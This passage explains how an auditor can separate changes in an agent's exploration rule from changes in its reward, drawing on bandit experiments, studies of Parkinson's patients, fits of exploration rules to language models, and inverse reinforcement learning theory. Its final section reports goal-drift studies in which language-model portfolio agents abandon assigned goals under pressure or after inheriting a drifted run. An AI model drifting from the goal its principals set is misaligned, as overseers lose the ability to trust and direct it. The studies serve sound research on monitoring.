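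People favoured the risky arm when the values were equal (p = 0.000005 for the difference between the two arrangements). They responded less to the gap between two risky arms than between two safe ones, but this effect was weak (p = 0.07). When the researchers fitted the regression to every choice, all three weights were positive (w₁ = 0.166, w₂ = 0.175, w₃ = 0.005). A model with all three terms explained the choices better than one with only a bonus or only Thompson sampling.

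The third weight is statistically reliable but small. Because V/TU divides the gap by total uncertainty, the total weight on the gap is w₁ + w₃/TU. When total uncertainty is 1 point, the Thompson term raises this weight only from 0.166 to 0.171. To double the weight, total uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.03 points, which is likely only when both arms are safe. These data therefore support a bonus much more strongly than Thompson sampling as a large part of everyday exploration.

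The design can also distinguish a bonus from one sort of reward change. If a person came to like arm 1 for its own sake, their choices would shift towards it whether it was safe or risky, whereas a bonus would favour whichever arm was risky. A taste for risk is also part of what the person wants, but it is harder to rule out because it too would favour the risky arm. It should persist after the person has learned that arm's average, while a bonus should fade. The researchers note that people usually avoid risk, which would shift choices towards the safe arm, but they didn't set out to separate a taste for risk from a bonus.

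The scale problem from softmax also remains. If points came to matter twice as much to a person, w₁ and w₂ would double in a regression on points, and w₃ would stay the same. Less noise in the part of the rule that w₁ and w₂ describe would have the same effect.

### Exploration in Parkinson's disease

A recent clinical study used such models to locate a change in behaviour. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration*, Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026) tested 34 patients with Parkinson’s shortly before their next dose of levodopa, a drug that replenishes dopamine, and 34 others after a dose. The control group was 35 people with nerve damage outside the brain. In each round, participants had 25 clicks to collect points from a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar numbers of points.

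Only 3 percent of the unmedicated patients' clicks went to a tile they had already tried, compared with 16 percent for medicated patients and 26 percent for controls. This could mean that the unmedicated patients chose more randomly, gave unknown tiles a larger bonus, or failed to infer the value of a tile from its neighbours. Meder and colleagues fitted a model with a separate parameter for each possibility. The bonus was larger in unmedicated patients than in either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), while the average softmax temperature didn't differ. Unmedicated patients also generalised less between tiles than controls did.

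The temperature result is some evidence against the possibility that these patients simply cared less about points. If points mattered less to them while the value of information and the noise stayed the same, the fitted bonus and the fitted temperature would both rise by the same factor, because the model measures both relative to points. The results show a higher bonus but no detected difference in temperature. However, temperatures varied much more among the unmedicated patients, so the study could have missed a difference.

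The researchers also replaced softmax with epsilon-greedy in the model, which made its predictions worse in all three groups. The medicated and unmedicated groups consisted of different people, and the unmedicated patients had taken levodopa only about four hours earlier. Testing the same patients in both states would give more convincing evidence about the drug's effect.

### Fitting the rules to language models

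Researchers have also fitted exploration rules to language models. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the two-armed task and on a harder one with four arms, whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers modelled choices as softmax over the score

estimated value + φ × standard deviation + ρ × (1 if the agent chose this arm last time, otherwise 0).

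Here φ is an uncertainty bonus, ρ is a tendency to repeat choices, and the softmax temperature captures random exploration.

In the two-armed task, models that answered immediately chose more randomly than people and had a smaller bonus. Reasoning before answering generally increased the bonus and reduced the randomness. OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting had a larger bonus than people and chose less randomly. In the four-armed task, reasoning helped less. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ stayed negative even with reasoning, so they avoided the arms they knew least about, although the drift made those arms worth checking.

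These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may explore differently. But the comparison shows that switching on reasoning can change how a model explores even when its payoffs and its instructions to maximise them stay the same.

A second analysis in the paper asks whether exploration declines as a model learns. It adds random noise to each arm's average payoff and lets the size of the noise shrink as

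1 / (pulls + 1)^α.

When α is 0.5, the noise shrinks like the posterior of the Thompson sampler in the earlier example, whose variance is 1/(n + 1). When α is 0, the noise never shrinks, much like softmax with a constant temperature. The estimates of α were close to 0 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their exploration looked more like softmax with a constant temperature. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, α was 0.288 without reasoning and 0.391 with it.

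#### What a fitted parameter can hide

A fitted temperature doesn't prove that a model follows softmax. When the same rule was fitted to choices made by three known algorithms, raising ε in an epsilon-greedy agent increased the fitted temperature, which is reasonable, since both make choices more random. But raising the bonus in a UCB agent also increased the fitted temperature, although UCB involves no randomness. The fits also gave all three algorithms a tendency to repeat choices regardless of reward, which none of them has. The method recovered the true parameters from simulated agents that followed the fitted rule, so these errors came from assuming the wrong rule.

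The sampling temperature could also have affected the results, so the researchers ran the models that answer without built-in reasoning at low, default and high temperatures, with identical prompts. They found no systematic change in the fitted parameters in either task. The differences between conditions were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so the test can't exclude a modest effect.

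*DORA Explorer* (2026) gives one reason why raising the temperature might have little effect, which is that the sampled text may still describe the same action. This matters less when the model replies with only the name of an arm. Even then, if the most likely arm has a probability of 0.999, doubling the temperature lowers it only to 0.97.

A model's choices may also look random under the fitted rule even though the model would repeat them given the same history. For example, the model might follow a pattern unrelated to estimated values. Submitting each prompt several times would help distinguish such a pattern from randomness, as the repeated trials did in the apple game.

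The wording of a task can also affect how much a model explores. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the language model OLMo 3.1 32B chose among arms with neutral names made of letters and numbers. In one set of conditions with high, noiseless payoffs, it had tried an average of 2.5 different arms by the tenth turn when the task was framed as a bandit, but only 1.4 when it was about a farm and 1.2 when it was about clothing. An auditor who compared a model's exploration across two such tasks could mistake an effect of the wording for a change in the model. The tests should therefore use the same names and story before and after a suspected change.

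#### Exploration that earns nothing

In most bandit tasks, a choice provides both information and reward, so an observer can't tell which the agent was after. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. The task has four buttons, one of which shows red 90 percent of the time, while the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the unusual one. Only this answer counts, so pressing a button provides information but no reward.

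This lets researchers measure separately how well an agent gathers evidence and how well it uses that evidence. To measure the second, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an agent would have succeeded if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. They tested people and 36 combinations of language model and setting. In the eight models run at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points but the losses from poor evidence-gathering by only 3.0. Every language model gathered evidence less effectively than people did.

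They also fitted a softmax rule with a built-in schedule that makes its choices sharper as evidence accumulates. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. No button gave a reward, so this could only be a failure to use the evidence when exploring. In an ordinary bandit, an observer might have taken the same behavior for indifference between the rewards.

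### Learning the rule while the reward is fixed

In all these studies, the experimenter sets the reward for each choice. They can keep the rewards fixed while changing the agent's uncertainty, the number of choices left or the drug it has taken, and see how its exploration responds. They can also change one reward by a known amount, as Pisupati and colleagues did, and see which choices change. An auditor who can put an agent in a test environment could use either approach to learn its rule before trying to explain a change in its ordinary behaviour.

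Even if the payoffs stay constant, the reward can change, because a rat values water less once it has drunk its fill. Mixing trial types within a session helps, since a change in thirst then affects all of them.

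## What an auditor must assume about the agent

An auditor who assumes the wrong exploration rule may report a reward change that never happened (a false alarm), miss one that did happen, or get the ranking right but the size of the gaps wrong. The table gives an example for each combination, with the event that causes the error in brackets. It covers an auditor who sees choices but not payoffs and doesn't first check whether the assumed rule fits. In a bandit, entropy-regularised policies are the same as softmax, so assuming either leads to the same errors.

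| True rule | Auditor assumes epsilon-greedy | Auditor assumes softmax | Auditor assumes Thompson sampling | Auditor assumes an optimism bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | – | Wrong size (ε falls) | Wrong size (pulls add up) | Wrong size (pulls add up) |
| Softmax | Missed change (B and C swap values) | – | Wrong size (pulls add up) | Wrong size (pulls add up) |
| Entropy-regularised, several steps | False alarm (τ falls) | False alarm (τ falls) | False alarm (τ falls) | False alarm (τ falls) |
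| Thompson sampling | False alarm (posteriors narrow) | False alarm (posteriors narrow) | – | Wrong size (bonus doesn't match) |
| Optimism bonus | False alarm (c rises) | False alarm (c rises) | False alarm (c rises) | – |

The errors marked "pulls add up" occur even if nothing about the agent changes. With two arms and ε fixed at 0.3, an epsilon-greedy agent keeps picking A 85 percent of the time. A Thompson sampler would become more certain that A is better with more pulls, so an auditor who assumes the agent uses Thompson sampling can explain the constant share only by a shrinking gap between the arms' rewards. If the auditor sets the prior and noise variances to 1, the inferred gap is 0.28 after 100 rounds and 0.09 after 1,000.

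Chan and colleagues measured the practical effect of such mistakes. In their simulations, a learner asked for one of four arms in each of 50 rounds, and a robot that never saw the payoffs decided which arm to pull. Compared with no help, a robot trained to help epsilon-greedy learners raised such a learner's total reward by 2.13, while a robot trained for Thompson samplers lowered it by 2.18. In the reverse case, the robot trained for epsilon-greedy learners still raised a Thompson sampler's reward by 0.33, compared with 0.60 for the robot trained for Thompson samplers. These figures measure how useful the help was, not how well the robot could detect a new reward.

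### Two mistakes worked through

Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent's ε falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and the auditor assumes softmax. The probabilities of choosing A, B and C go from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The log-odds of A against B and of A against C both rise from ln 8 = 2.08 to ln 48 = 3.87, a factor of 1.86, so their ratio is still 1. The auditor concludes that the temperature has fallen or that all rewards have grown by a factor of 1.86, and that the ranking of policies has not changed.

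That conclusion about the ranking is correct, but the auditor's estimates of the values are wrong in both periods. B and C seem equally bad to the auditor, although B is worth 0.6 and C is worth nothing. If A stopped working, the auditor would expect the agent to choose B and C equally often, but with ε at 0.06 it would pick B 97 percent of the time.

The factor also depends on the number of arms. With two arms, the same fall in ε multiplies the log-odds by 2.00 instead of 1.86. An auditor who watches the agent in both kinds of situation and assumes a single temperature will wrongly infer that the stakes in the two-armed situations have grown by about 8 percent relative to the others.

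Suppose the agent follows softmax with tau at 0.5, the auditor assumes epsilon-greedy, and B and C swap values. The probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.631, 0.284 and 0.085 to 0.631, 0.085 and 0.284. A is still the most common action, and the other two still total 0.369, so the auditor's estimate of ε stays at 0.55 and the agent seems unchanged. If B's value had risen to 0.8 instead, the estimate would have risen to 0.67, and the auditor would have mistaken a new reward for extra exploration.

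This auditor could have discovered the mistake by checking whether the agent picks the non-modal arms equally often. The agent initially picks B 3.3 times as often as C, and an auditor has a good chance of noticing that within about 80 rounds.

### Which mistakes leave the inferred reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent may depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while their lenient standard requires only that it have the same optimal policies.

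The softmax model, called Boltzmann-rational, applies softmax to each action's optimal value, which is its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An auditor who assumes this model will meet the lenient standard exactly when, in every state, the real agent gives every action a positive probability and the optimal actions the highest probability.

Epsilon-greedy agents can satisfy this condition, because each of the K actions has a probability of at least ε/K and the best action has the highest probability. But ε must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent must have learned the optimal values and divide its greedy choices evenly among equally good actions. A Q-learner that has finished learning qualifies. An agent that avoids the cliff because it expects to stumble does not qualify, since the cliff route is optimal. Skalse and Abate also exclude entropy-regularised agents, which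 may choose a suboptimal action most often. By the same test, a Thompson sampler can fail if it has three or more arms, and a UCB agent fails because it gives all but one action a probability of zero.

Under the strict standard, an auditor who assumes the softmax model can be wrong only about the temperature. That error rescales the inferred reward but preserves the ranking. The same is true of the weight on entropy in the entropy-regularised model. Epsilon-greedy fails the strict standard, as in the first example, where B and C seemed equal.

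With any smooth exploration rule, it may be hard to avoid confusing exploration with reward scale. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that a continuous rule whose choices don't depend on the scale of the reward must make the same choices for every reward. Shrinking any reward towards zero leaves such a rule's choices unchanged, so by continuity they must match its choices for a reward of exactly zero. A continuous rule that responds to rewards at all must therefore respond to their scale. Epsilon-greedy is an exception because it isn't continuous, and its choices jump when one arm overtakes another.

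The model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no mistakes, even under the lenient standard, because it assumes that the agent's actions are the full set of optimal actions. If they differ from the truly optimal ones in any state, the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true reward.

### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

In tasks with several steps, the auditor also needs the agent's discount factor and the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action leads to each state. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three usual models (optimality, softmax and entropy regularisation) tolerates an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities under either standard. The proof covers any rule whose choices don't change under potential shaping or redistribution over next states, including epsilon-greedy with optimal values.

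The difficulty is that shaping cancels only at one discount factor. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.90 and the auditor assumes 0.95. Under the auditor's assumption, the choices can't reveal whether the reward includes a shaping term with a potential Φ of 100 at a certain door and zero elsewhere. At the agent's real discount factor, such a term adds

−Φ(starting state) + [sum over steps t of 0.90^t × (0.95 − 0.90) × Φ(next state)].

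This is worth an extra 5, discounted, each time the agent reaches the door. If the real rewards are around 1, an auditor who infers a reward with this term will believe the agent cares about little except the door.

Transition probabilities cause a similar problem. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 101 and −99 average 1, the same as rewards of 1 and 1. If the true probabilities are 51 and 49 percent, the first pair averages 3 and the second still averages 1.

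*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2023 that it would give one. The paper measures error with a distance between rewards that ignores differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, an error below 0.5 isn't guaranteed. The same is true of transition probabilities.

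There is also a proof that, for any continuous rule, two nearly opposite rewards can produce almost the same policy. Under softmax with tau at 0.5, arms worth 0.01, 0.006 and 0 have choice probabilities of 33.6, 33.4 and 33.0 percent. Negating the values gives 33.0, 33.3 and 33.7 percent. A small error in the estimated probabilities could therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how often they arise. An auditor can avoid many of them by distrusting rankings inferred from nearly even choices and by always using the same rule to choose the inferred reward, such as taking the one with the smallest average square. A constant mistake is also less harmful when the auditor is comparing two periods than when describing the reward, because if the agent's behaviour stays the same, the auditor will infer the same wrong reward twice and report no change.

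This protection can fail when exploration changes. In the earlier undiscounted choice between L (worth 1), M (worth 0.5) and R, which leads to two options worth 0.8 each, R's payoff lies 60 percent of the way from M to L. An auditor who correctly assumes entropy regularisation but discounts the second step by 0.9 would estimate that figure at 67 percent when tau is 0.5 and 61 percent when tau is 0.1, so the fall in tau looks like a small change of reward.

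### Why behaviour alone cannot determine both rule and reward

An auditor who doesn't know the agent's exploration rule must make further assumptions to infer it together with the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. The exploration rule is part of the planner. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

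Suppose an agent always picks A. It may like A and pick what it likes, dislike A and pick what it likes least, or have no preferences and pick A anyway. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing the agent for longer can't rule any of them out.

An auditor might then prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But strange pairs can be almost that simple. In one, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Given a description of the behaviour, this pair takes only a few more lines of code. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart with the reward and the planner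 both reversed, which produces the same behaviour and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that sensible explanations of human behaviour are probably more complex than the strange ones, because they must specify the size of every human bias. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They support this claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. It is less convincing for a bandit agent, whose real program may have only five lines, but even for such an agent, a preference for simplicity wouldn't rule out the mirror image.

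The argument also covers changes over time, because the situation an agent responds to can include its whole history. When A's share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the auditor can explain the drop by a change in either the planner or the reward alone, and simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between the two explanations.

One objection is that simplicity depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short, which seems a mild restriction.

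Their solution is to add "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be learned from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. The rat experiments also relied on the normative assumption that a thirsty rat wants water. Another approach is to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate mention a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues that tried this and ran into significant practical difficulties.

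If the agent is artificial, an auditor can often read its program and see that it draws a random arm with probability ε. That evidence comes from outside the agent's behaviour, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Reading the program helps less when the agent is a trained network whose decision procedure nobody wrote down.

### Treating the agent as a learner

An approximately correct model of the agent may still be much better than none. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated agents on a grid of 25 cells with 25 possible rewards, so the observer initially gave each reward a probability of 4 percent. The agents chose actions by softmax. Some knew their environment from the start, and others learned it by trial and error.

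When the observer treated a learner as an agent that already knew its environment, or the reverse, it gave the true reward a probability of just over 4 percent after 181 runs. The observer did much better with a learning model, even one with the wrong value of the learning parameter λ. This parameter runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the agent relies on the rewards it collects later in a run rather than on its own estimates of them. When the true λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8.

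This doesn't contradict the results of Skalse and Abate. The observer had only 25 candidate rewards, so it could not infer a huge imaginary payoff at a door. It also knew that the agent used softmax and knew the temperature. The experiment shows that learning models can be fairly robust to a wrong learning parameter, but not that they are robust to a wrong exploration rule.

An agent's choices while it is learning can also reveal preferences that its choices after learning don't. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, each of two actions gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either action. But a learner that gets a banana will tend to repeat the action if it likes bananas and switch if it doesn't, so an observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from the learner's next choice.

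Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer rewards directly from the steps by which an agent improves. They assume that after each action the agent changes its policy parameters by

learning rate × discount × reward × (direction that makes the action more likely).

An observer who knows the other terms can work out the reward from the size of the change. Since the observer sees only actions, the method must first estimate the policy at each stage, which it does by pooling neighbouring runs as if they came from one policy. Larger pools reduce sampling error but mix policies that differ more. An auditor faces the same trade-off when choosing how long a period to average over.

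The method requires a known learning rule, a known and small learning rate, and a record of every state and action. The learning rate multiplies the reward in the formula, so an auditor who assumes half the true rate will infer rewards twice as large, which is again only a rescaling. A more serious limit is that the method assumes the reward stays fixed while the agent learns.

### Information that restores the separation

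A known schedule lets the auditor predict what exploration alone should do, such as how far A's share should rise as ε falls. For softmax, an auditor who knows tau can also detect a rescaling of the rewards. The schedule helps most with entropy-regularised agents, because the auditor can calculate when a fall in tau should reverse a preference. For UCB, the schedule gives the size of the bonus. Plain Thompson sampling has no exploration parameter to schedule, so the auditor needs the prior, the noise variance and the pull counts instead. A log of the parameter values actually used is better than a schedule, which the agent may not have followed.

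If an agent logs its action probabilities, the auditor doesn't have to estimate them from counts. For softmax, detecting a fall in the ratio of log-odds from 0.4 to 0.2 took about 1,000 rounds in each period using counts, but one round in each is enough with logged probabilities. One round also shows an epsilon-greedy agent's ε and the arm with the highest estimated value. For entropy-regularised agents, logging the probabilities in every state gives the whole policy. Thompson samplers usually don't calculate their probabilities, but an auditor can estimate them by repeating the draws many times. For UCB, every probability is 0 or 1, so the auditor should log the scores and bonuses instead.

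Evaluation with exploration off shows which option the agent rates highest. This works for epsilon-greedy agents, for Thompson samplers if the auditor replaces the draws with posterior means, and for bandit UCB agents if c is set to zero. It is less useful for softmax agents, because their choices no longer show how far apart the arms' values are. The auditor can make up for this with extra tests. Offering only B and C shows which of the two the agent rates higher. Once the agent has learned the value of a new arm that sometimes gives A's reward and sometimes C's, offering that arm against B helps to show where B lies between A and C.

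An auditor needs separate values for the task reward alone if the agent is entropy-regularised or has learned a novelty bonus into its value function. Turning off the randomness of an entropy-regularised agent's choices doesn't remove the bonus for later randomness from its values. In the two-action example, an agent trained with tau at 0.5 would still go right, although left gives more reward.

Freezing the agent's learning keeps its estimates constant while the auditor collects choices. This helps with every rule that chooses at random, especially Thompson sampling, where each pull would otherwise change the probabilities, and networks with policy churn. A fully frozen UCB agent would repeat a single choice, so the auditor should freeze its averages but let the counts grow. Freezing the agent during each audit doesn't rule out learning between audits.

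To rule that out, the auditor needs the outcomes the agent observed, whatever exploration rule it uses. These outcomes are most useful for Thompson sampling and UCB, where they also determine how much the agent should explore.

An auditor can address the scale problem with a reference choice whose value gap is known and fixed. Suppose a softmax agent also chooses between two options whose values differ by 0.5, and the auditor has reason to believe that this gap hasn't changed. The agent picks the better option 73 percent of the time at tau = 0.5 and 92 percent of the time at tau = 0.2. If all the log-odds among A, B and C grow 2.5 times but the agent still picks the better reference option 73 percent of the time, the rewards have grown and the temperature has not changed. About 100 reference choices in each period are enough to tell 73 from 92 percent.

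An auditor who knows the pull counts can use the same method to calibrate a Thompson sampler's width multiplier or a UCB agent's c. For an entropy-regularised agent, the auditor must use two reference options that leave the same choices open afterwards. The method is unnecessary for epsilon-greedy agents, because their exploration doesn't depend on gaps. It relies on a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the auditor can establish that the reference gap is fixed only from outside knowledge.

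Response times can help an auditor when the agent is a person or an animal, because both tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can reveal preferences from noisy choices without assuming a form for the noise. Response times can also help with the scale problem. In a common model of decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Caring more about the outcome speeds up the accumulation, which makes choices more consistent and faster. Being more cautious raises the threshold, which also makes choices more consistent but slows them down. Response times don't help with a program that calculates softmax probabilities, because it takes the same time however much better one option is.

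### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers who study goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from an assigned goal over time, also have to distinguish a change of goal from randomness. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave language models the role of a portfolio manager with the goal of either maximising profits or minimising carbon emissions. The available stocks made these goals conflict, and simulated news and emails encouraged the agent to pursue the goal it had not been assigned.

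The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues repeated every condition with 20 random seeds, which varied the news and emails, and averaged the scores.

The baseline and the repetitions control for some randomness, but the scoring introduces a bias. If the agent follows its goal better under pressure than in the baseline, the score is set to zero before averaging, so random differences can't cancel out. If these differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is 0.04 even when pressure has no effect, and doubling the standard deviation doubles this score. An agent that merely acts more randomly can therefore seem to drift more. This bias can't have mattered much for Claude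 3.5 Sonnet in the tests where the agent had to switch goals, because its investment score was zero in all 240 runs.

The size of the score also helps rule out randomness. An agent that divided its budget at random between the two kinds of stock would score about 0.5 against a perfect baseline. When the prompt stated the goal of minimising emissions without extra emphasis, the scores under pressure were between 0.25 and 0.37, which an increase in random choices could explain. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. Choosing evenly between the two kinds of stock can't explain scores that high, though money left uninvested also counts as drift.

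*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models hardly drifted over 30 steps of pressure. But several drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already abandoned the goal. Menon and colleagues left the sampling settings at the providers' defaults, which keeps a model's settings the same across conditions but doesn't make different models equally random. They used 10 seeds per condition, or 5 in a second environment where the agent ranked hospital patients, and the results often varied greatly between runs.

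One test changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run. The models almost always followed either the old goal or the new one completely, and mixtures were very rare. Independent random choices at each step would have produced mixtures, so epsilon-greedy-style exploration is a poor explanation. An early random choice might still have decided which goal a run followed, if the model then continued the pattern. With 10 runs per condition, the difference between 5 and 8 runs adopting the new goal is only about 1.5 standard errors.

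Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often failed to follow its goal fully until the prompt stated that the available budget included stocks it already held. An auditor who didn't test the wording would have mistaken this misunderstanding for a change of goal.

The models' weights stay fixed in these experiments, but the agent can still learn from its context, which keeps growing. Arike and colleagues tested which features of a long context cause drift. In most cases, the agents drifted much less when the earlier part of a run was replaced with one token repeated to the same length. When the messages to the agent were kept but its replies were replaced with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of these replies. They take this as suggestive evidence that the agents imitate patterns in their context, although most of the correlations behind it were not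 statistically significant.

Both papers mainly vary the pressures, prompts and histories, not the sampling temperature. To separate randomness from drift, a researcher could save a run just before the suspected change and continue it many times, with the same news and emails, at two or more temperatures. If nearly all the continuations abandon the goal at every temperature, sampling randomness after that point can't be the cause. If only some do, and their share rises with the temperature, randomness is at least part of the explanation.
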